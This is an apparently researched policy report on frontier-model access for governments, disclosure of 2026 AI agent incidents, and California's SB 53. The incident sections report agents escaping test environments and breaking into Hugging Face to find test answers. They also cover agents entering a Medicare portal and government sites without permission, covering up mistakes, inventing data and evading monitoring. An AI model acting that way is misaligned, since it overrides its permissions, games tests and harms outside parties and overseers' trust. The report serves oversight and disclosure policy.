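However, the extra money had not arrived by November. Cairncross is also one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing, and critics told AP that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The informal arrangement would make such interference harder to detect, since there may be no formal record of who told the staff what. If the three officials move, the centre will also lose some of its most senior people, at least from its daily work.

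Congress may soon learn more about the centre's capacity to use what developers tell it. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their oversight plans cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee could ask how many people at the centre read what developers send, how long a review takes, and whether a finding has ever changed an official's decision. The centre could answer these questions without revealing any company's secrets.

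## Which governments see new models before release

Other governments worry about the same models as the United States, but they cannot order an American company to show them a model before release. Britain's AISI has had the best access of any foreign body, because developers agreed to let it test many of their models early. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI early access to a major release, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials test new models before AISI did. The White House had dropped the request by mid-October, according to British accounts.

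### How AISI got early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing unreleased models by February 2024. Two months later it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models, according to AISI's blog. AISI also works with Anthropic and OpenAI. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft on tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. British law does not require developers to share their models with AISI.

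In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings, including those from a simulated attack on a company network, six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### The model AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Its announcement, which Mint quotes, described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". These were partners in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic formed around the first Mythos model to find and fix software flaws. The Financial Times (FT) then reported that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*,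 the FT called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

That claim seems too strong, because Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing an experimental version to the public. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

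Anthropic did not explain the decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report, says that some British officials suspected the US had requested it but could not confirm this. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. American officials therefore probably had some influence over who got the model, though this doesn't prove that they kept it from AISI.

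Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request to meet. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to the committee the same month that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1. He said that it still saw some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that its relationships let it "test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

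De Zoete seems to argue that AISI can learn what the newest generation of models can do without testing all of them. This is reasonable for capabilities, since the leading models tend to improve at about the same time. The argument is weaker for behaviour and safeguards, which can differ between companies and between versions. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

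### Washington asks to go first

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with Britain's AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico relied on a senior administration official and one other person, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

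An American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes the official's other reason: "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

The claim of a consistent policy is hard to check. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. If American officials had finished with Astra by then, OpenAI followed the policy. But AISI also had Claude Mythos Preview in April, before President Trump ordered any review, and Bloomberg described the September request as a change.

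The request had no legal force. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's report, describes the companies' choice as one between withholding their models from AISI and displeasing the White House. Anthropic had learned in June how quickly the Commerce Department could take its models off the market. Neither company confirmed that it had withheld Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol.

A government that tests a model second can end up with no time to test it before release. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and American officials keep it for 30 days, the longest review that Trump's order allows, AISI has 10 days. If the developer finishes 30 days before launch, the same review leaves AISI no time, even though nobody has refused it access. If both governments tested at the same time, each would have the full period.

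AISI can still use a public model after launch, as any customer can. But customers get a version with safeguards, and AISI measures hacking ability on versions without them. Mythos 5.1 wasn't on sale in Britain.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its early access.

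LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the Telegraph's view that Narayan's lobbying worked. Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

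AISI has since tested at least one newer American model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It published results on 1 December, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but it is unclear whether OpenAI supplied the model before release. By mid-November AISI had published no evaluation devoted to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, though it may have tested them without publishing anything.

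### Who had which model

The table lists the main releases of 2026 in rough order. An empty cell means the answer is unknown, because a government may have had access to a model without announcing it.

| Model | US government | AISI | Other governments | What AISI published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | | Yes, apparently before release | None for safety testing, as of May | Evaluation in April |
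| GPT-5.5 | | Yes, timing unknown | | Evaluation in spring |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Apparently tested in June | Yes, apparently before release | EU cybersecurity agency, from 10 September | Reports on an incident during testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Apparently before release | Not before release | EU cybersecurity agency did not have it in mid-September | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, for review | Yes, before release | | Results on 28 September and 1 December |
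| Claude Opus 5.5 | Asked to test before AISI | Reportedly withheld in September | | |
| GPT-6 Sol | Asked to test before AISI | Reportedly withheld in September | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | | |

AISI apparently saw Mythos 5 before release, since Anthropic's model card listed vulnerabilities that AISI had found. It apparently saw Mythos Preview too, since IT Pro reported that Anthropic had always included AISI until September.

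### Europe and the other allies

The European dispute over Mythos began with the June export controls. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Because this included Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company suspended the models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban also cut off people defending computer networks in partner countries.

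The Financial Times reported that the directive followed the discovery of a jailbreak. The European Commission replied that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

American firms were the first trusted partners to regain access to Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The model stayed limited to selected partners even after the controls ended, and Anthropic said it would work with the government to add more partners, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

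On 10 September, after months of talks, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5, the model that had alarmed European officials in June. ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched nine days earlier and American organisations were already using.

Australia, Canada, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to Britain's AISI, but none received Mythos Preview for safety testing. They can learn something through AISI, which agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with the Australian institute and has had a partnership with Canada's since 2024. AISI also describes informing policymakers in allied governments as part of its work. When AISI loses access to a model, these governments may lose a source of information too, although it isn't clear how much of a developer's confidential material AISI may pass on.

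Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI safety institute, told MLex that the June restrictions had unsettled the national institutes (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Delegates at a meeting in Seoul asked for earlier access to relevant information from the US government before it took similar action again. This is a modest request, since a government could warn its allies about a coming restriction without giving them the model.

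### What decides access

The developer's home country matters most. The American government can ask an American company to cooperate, and it can impose export controls if asking isn't enough. The June directive restricted access by nationality, so it shut out Anthropic's foreign staff and would have shut out even a British official with the highest UK security clearance.

AISI has gained more access to models before release than other foreign institutes because of its voluntary agreements and technical skill. Developers benefit when it finds flaws they can fix, so a country without experienced testers has less to offer in return for access.

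Market size seems to matter less. The EU is a much larger market than Britain and has legal powers over AI models that Britain lacks, yet ENISA waited until September for Mythos 5, which AISI was testing in July. A large market gives a government leverage because companies want to sell there, so it helps little when a company offers a model only to selected American organisations.

This also limits what a British testing law could achieve. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent tests. A law could require testing before a model is sold in Britain, which would affect widely sold models such as Opus 5.5. It would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, and in mid-June Anthropic could not have shown Mythos 5 to British testers without defying the American directive.

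### Should the home government go first?

The American argument is that the officials who protect American government networks, like other defenders, should get a head start. This makes most sense for a model such as Mythos 5.1, which few people can use, and less for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which the companies launched two days before Politico's report. Once a model is on the market, making AISI wait for it protects little except the version without safeguards.

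Each extra recipient is also another place where secrets could leak or a test could go wrong. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only around the end of September. Even with access, it could not have run those tests on Mythos 5.1 at launch. But American developers had similar accidents, and the official who defended the request did not mention AISI's security in the remarks that other outlets quoted.

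Other countries can make the same argument for early access as the United States. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have recently suffered AI-assisted cyberattacks. Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Early access might not have prevented the break-in, because the agent was apparently still being tested. But governments use much of the same software, and a flaw that American officials fix in their own systems may remain unfixed elsewhere.

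Britain has also used frontier AI for defence. Narayan said in October that two government pilots had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities with it, and that officials were working to patch such flaws faster.

Whether the United States gains from going first depends partly on what AISI would have found. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than the American centre. If he is right, leaving AISI out means testers find fewer flaws before release, including flaws that would hurt Americans. A short head start, perhaps a week to check federal networks, would serve the White House's stated purpose, but the published accounts of the request mention no time limit.

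Some analysts think the request was about more than security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models could therefore look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

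President Trump's remarks support part of this reading. In the week of Politico's report, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York proposing a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The October reversal suggests that the White House did not feel strongly about AISI in particular, or that it thought early access for Britain was a minor concession.

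### What the public loses

AISI publishes some of its findings, so when it loses access to a model, the public may lose a report as well. The American centre is a poor substitute because officials told it to stop publishing, among them Sean Cairncross, who heads the office that asked to go first. In practice, the September request favoured the American centre, which rarely publishes on American models, over AISI, which often does.

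In AISI's December results, the hardest test, in its staff's view, was a simulated company network called Zero Energy that they had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time they used it, in just over five hours and without human help. AISI explained that the network had no human defenders and that the models ran without their usual safeguards. It also warned that the results were a lower bound, because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before. Readers would have more reason to doubt such a result if a company published it about its own product.

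The loss is smaller for some developers than for others. AISI has tested Google's models, but no post on its blog is devoted to a Gemini model, so its access to Google has given the public little. AISI also depends on the goodwill of the companies it writes about. Its August report described unauthorised actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, and within weeks Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. OpenAI still supplied GPT-6 Astra, which is evidence against the idea that developers were punishing AISI, but Anthropic has not said why it withheld its model, so outsiders can only guess.

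AISI could remove some of the guesswork by publishing the date it receives each new model, even when it keeps the results private. The date would not help an attacker. Publishing the dates would have let Parliament and the public see the gap in September without waiting for a newspaper to find it.

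## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026, and when

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as web browsers) repeatedly got into computers that their developers had no right to use. Many of the agents were still in training or testing, so no customer was watching them, and the computers' owners had to spot the intrusion themselves or be told about it. OpenAI told one victim on the day it realised what had happened, and another victim four weeks after finding out.

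An empty cell in the table means the date is unclear.

| Incident | Developer learned | Those affected learned | A government learned | Public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July |
| Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests, from April | In a review after the Hugging Face intrusion | | | 30 July | Anthropic |
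| Google test, May | | | | September | Google, which confirmed it |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | | | | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI agents on US government websites | | | | 25 September | OpenAI and the press |
| 53 images from ChatGPT users posted online by OpenAI agents | | | | 25 September | OpenAI |

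Anthropic found its cases by searching for them. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* describes three occasions when Claude models reached the internet from misconfigured hacking tests and got into real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the public may have waited about three months to learn of the incidents. Google took about four months to confirm its own incident.

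Developers also choose what to call an incident. On 25 September OpenAI said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Mother Jones, the company did not consider this a breach, while Axios described attempts to hack US government sites. A rule that required companies to report only "breaches" would let OpenAI decide for itself whether the incident counted as one.

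### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered the intrusion into its systems itself. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a hacking test and into those systems to look for the test's answers. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

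Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity inside its network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and on 21 July it told the public.

OpenAI could have understood the danger much earlier. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI lists the signs that its staff saw before the attack:

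- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a system that stores software packages. They shut it down, told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents got out again through a different flaw.

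The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the message board meant. A duty to report to a government would probably not have helped in June, because the people who would have written the report did not think they had anything serious to report.

The aftermath is good evidence that a developer can publish a detailed account of an incident. OpenAI (2026) called its first notice preliminary and added to it. A week later, for example, it said the agents had also used four accounts on four other services and that it was contacting the services' owners directly. Hugging Face published its own technical account in late July. On 26 August OpenAI released its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents had behaved.

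In its report, OpenAI names the flawed software, gives a day-by-day sequence of events and admits to missed warnings, but keeps one affected company anonymous. OpenAI published it 44 days after the attack ended, after reporting the flaws to JFrog and helping it check the fixes. No comparable report exists for the other incidents in the table.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to independently examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI had little to gain from silence once the victim had announced the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that state incident laws arguably did not cover the case, so the law may not have required OpenAI to disclose anything.

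### OpenAI's promise to report

The wiki incident became public because outside researchers investigated it. OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

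According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents and that it was already working with dozens of regulators around the world. On 16 September it committed to investigating and reporting misalignment, meaning cases where an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions. It also disclosed six new examples, in which models covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission.

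The promise came with deadlines, which an Australian official, citing news reports, described in an email two days later. OpenAI would publish an incident that was "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needed a minor investigation within twelve. These deadlines are much firmer than the word "advisable" in the company's May framework. But OpenAI apparently decides when an incident is ready, and so when the six days begin. The official mentioned no deadline for incidents that need a long investigation.

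Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that a voluntary framework would not go far enough. He wanted legislators to expand existing laws so that the public would hear about the next incident whichever company it came from. The omission of the Australian Medicare intrusion from the six examples supports his case, since OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks.

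### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and its statistics portal offers researchers aggregate figures on health spending. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model researching Australian medical spending got past the portal's access controls and read non-public files. Neither the government nor OpenAI has found any evidence that the agent saw patient records.

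OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of past agent activity, which it had begun partly because of Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company's security team had documented the case by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* counts 84 days between the intrusion and the notice. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for up to 55 of those days, then knew for at least 29 without telling the agency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not raise the matter, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by *Culmea ironiei*, from Romania's Antena 3. Altman may not have known about it.

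OpenAI's email to the Australian government arrived at 2.42 in the morning, at an address where members of the public send security tips and which staff check once a day. Its five paragraphs mainly described a security vulnerability, but they also explained that OpenAI's model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a small test file on the server. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

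### What the government did with two weeks' notice

| Date in September | Who learned of the intrusion | Days since the email |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 1 |
| 15 | The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency | 5 |
| 17 | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible | 7 |
| 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 |
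| 24 | The public | 14 |

The technical staff acted fairly quickly once they had read the email. They began testing OpenAI's claim after the weekend, on Monday 14 September, confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the impact as low, which may explain why the news was slow to reach more senior officials. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI on Wednesday but could not arrange a call with its security team in San Francisco until Tuesday 22 September. Gallagher said that officials had no clear picture of what the agent had done until that briefing, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*.

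By then officials were also worried about publicity. On 18 September someone in Gallagher's office read about OpenAI's six new examples and asked whether the company would also publish the Medicare case. Garrett McDonald, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to make nothing public "without mutual agreement". The next day one of the minister's staff suggested briefing the AI Safety Institute early the following week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

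The government had reasonable grounds to wait. Its staff were still searching the logs for anything OpenAI had missed, and had just formed a team to repair the coding faults in the government's statistics services. Because the portal was already offline, the extra days probably put nobody at risk. But requiring both sides to agree to disclosure would have let either one keep the matter secret indefinitely, and OpenAI and the government both had something to be embarrassed about.

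Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion two days after the technical briefing, while he was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, urging countries to rein in AI. He had just spoken to Altman by phone and expressed "extreme concern" about the delay. The government may have been waiting for the facts, or it may have chosen a convenient moment. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that the opposition's deputy leader, Jane Hume, declined to comment when journalists asked her about the timing.

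The public can follow all this because Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Three weeks earlier, US officials had refused to release any of their 60 pages on pre-release reviews.

### The hearing of 6 October

Altman declined to appear before the Australian parliament's committee on AI and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed speaking to those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He told the committee that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information. He agreed with a suggestion that the Medicare intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

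OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Kwon said the company would now notify those affected immediately and give them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none. He said it would tell the authorities within days if it did find any. Both companies said they would welcome a mandatory reporting law, which the government was considering.

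The hearing also showed the limits of questioning a company in public. A committee member asked Kwon whether OpenAI had used AI to draft its email to Services Australia. He said he did not think so but would check. A few days later Guardian Australia reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the wording and formatting, and that people had checked the final text.

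### Tens of thousands of incidents

The table covers a tiny fraction of the incidents developers have recorded. On 26 September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed safeguards, escaped test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. Many were not yet public, and the total could grow.

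The number may be less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The sources said most had caused no known real-world harm. Developers also run their models a very large number of times. Anthropic designed one test so that Claude Opus 5.5 could finish the task only by escaping, and reported that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

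For attempts like these, a rate in a system card with an explanation of the test is more useful to the public than 15,000 separate reports would be. Incidents that affect someone outside the company are different, because that person may need to fix a flaw or warn customers. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about such incidents, far more than have been publicly named. After his announcement, Albanese said there had been dozens of other cases, which he had not known about when he made it. OpenAI could regularly publish how many organisations it has notified, in which countries, and how long each one waited to be told, without identifying any of them.

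OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models that search about 50 petabytes of records for these cases, using around 7,000 specialised chips. Altman said the review had been slower than the company wanted because it was trying to balance transparency against understanding the logs and working with the affected organisations.

### How long a developer should wait

Software security has dealt with a similar conflict for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which O'Brien and colleagues want to adapt for dangerous AI capabilities. A researcher tells a software company about a flaw, waits a fixed period, and then publishes, usually whether or not the company has fixed it. The deadline keeps the company from putting off a fix indefinitely.

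The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles many of these reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the company issues a fix within that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can install the fix. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it publicly names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw but withholds the details.

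All of these rules require the finder to promptly report a flaw to the people who can fix it. OpenAI did this with JFrog, which heard about the first flaw a day after OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of the software store. With Medicare, it waited at least 29 days. The public heard about the Medicare intrusion 43 days after the latest date on which OpenAI could have discovered it, just inside CERT's limit. Project Zero's seven-day rule would have required much earlier publication if it covered an agent that had used the flaw by accident, but the team wrote it with deliberate attackers in mind. By most software standards, the public heard about the intrusion reasonably soon, but the portal's owner heard far too late.

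That delay left the portal open. If OpenAI had sent its email on 12 August and Services Australia had taken the same five days to act, the portal would have gone offline on 17 August instead of 15 September. Between those dates, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it without an account or a password. No evidence has emerged that anybody did, and the portal held little of value, but OpenAI's agents also got into systems that hold more of value.

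OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it needed to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum argues more generally that tight deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports when they assume the company has already found the cause. This is a fair objection to demanding a full report within a few days, but a poor reason to delay telling the victim, who often holds much of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI could not be sure what its agents had done until it asked Hugging Face, which recognised the credentials that same day. It makes sense to fix the weakness before announcing it publicly, but only the system's owner can fix it, so the owner has to be told first.

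Arnold and Llerena suggest a way to meet both concerns. If a quick report would hinder efforts to contain the damage, a law could require a simple notice that something has happened, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. OpenAI did roughly this for Hugging Face, with a preliminary notice in July and a full report five weeks later.

A security researcher who finds a software flaw usually wants to publish it, and the threat of publication pushes the software company to act. When an AI agent breaks into something, however, the finder is usually the developer whose agent did it, and the victim may prefer silence too. A disclosure deadline will not do much if both can quietly ignore it, so somebody else has to enforce it.

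Australia's planned reporting law could set a deadline for notifying the government. It would also need to name the office that receives the notice. Services Australia took a day and a half to open OpenAI's email, and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion eight days after that.

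## California's split between published and confidential reports

California already has a law of the kind Australia is considering, which sets a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents and names the office that receives the reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must publish their safety policies and a report on each model they release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use in-house, and the office keeps both confidential.

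SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 makes companies disclose what they know so that later laws can be better. But when evidence is disclosed confidentially, only the people allowed to read it can use it.

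### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Since companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, outsiders can't always tell who is covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the Institute for Law and AI, found that OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers.

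A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. It must also comply with the framework, which makes its safety commitments legally binding.

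However, the company writes its own commitments. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures, so a framework full of phrases such as "as appropriate" can be legal and easy to comply with.

The transparency report is due before or when a developer releases a new frontier model, and it can be a system card. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

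If this law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, Google would probably have had to publish its results five weeks earlier. The law has no exception for "experimental" releases. It does exempt giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Google said it used experimental releases to collect feedback. But it is hard to argue that this exemption covers a product open to hundreds of millions of people.

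The published risk summaries deal only with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
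- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

LawAI reads the definition as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs a model to carry out, whatever the damage. On that reading, the definition doesn't address one of the main fears about models such as Claude Mythos, that criminals will use them.

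### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

| Document | Who provides it | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; only large ones include risk results | By the model's release | Anyone |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | The office, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies |
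| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Staff with a specific need to know |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

An incident report needs only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know after an AI agent breaks out of a test, such as how hard it was to escape, how quickly staff noticed and whether there had been earlier warnings. The law requires none of these details, and they argue that officials need investigative powers to get them.

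SB 53 exempts the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and reports from whistleblowers from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of FOIA, so the public cannot obtain them. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report about an unfixed flaw, but the exemption has no time limit, so it still applies years after the flaw is fixed.

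The office and the state's attorney general are allowed but not required to share incident reports, and they must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive redacted copies. The clause on sharing reports does not mention the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find restrictions of this kind confusing because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security.

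Two other clauses could keep reports from reaching California at all. The office may designate a federal reporting rule as a substitute, and a developer that follows that rule doesn't have to report to the state. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal testing agreement counts as a contract, a secrecy clause in it might therefore override a duty to report to California.

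Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

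### What outsiders have learned so far

Outsiders have learned almost nothing from the confidential reports. Early in 2026 the office had not yet released its official reporting system and gave only contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, now links to a secure portal but does not show how many reports have arrived. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the office, but it is unknown how many of its staff can assess a frontier model.

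The office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The state's register of such reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none in August 2026. The office must combine and anonymise the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might easily trace an anonymised incident to its company, which gives the office a reason to disclose very little.

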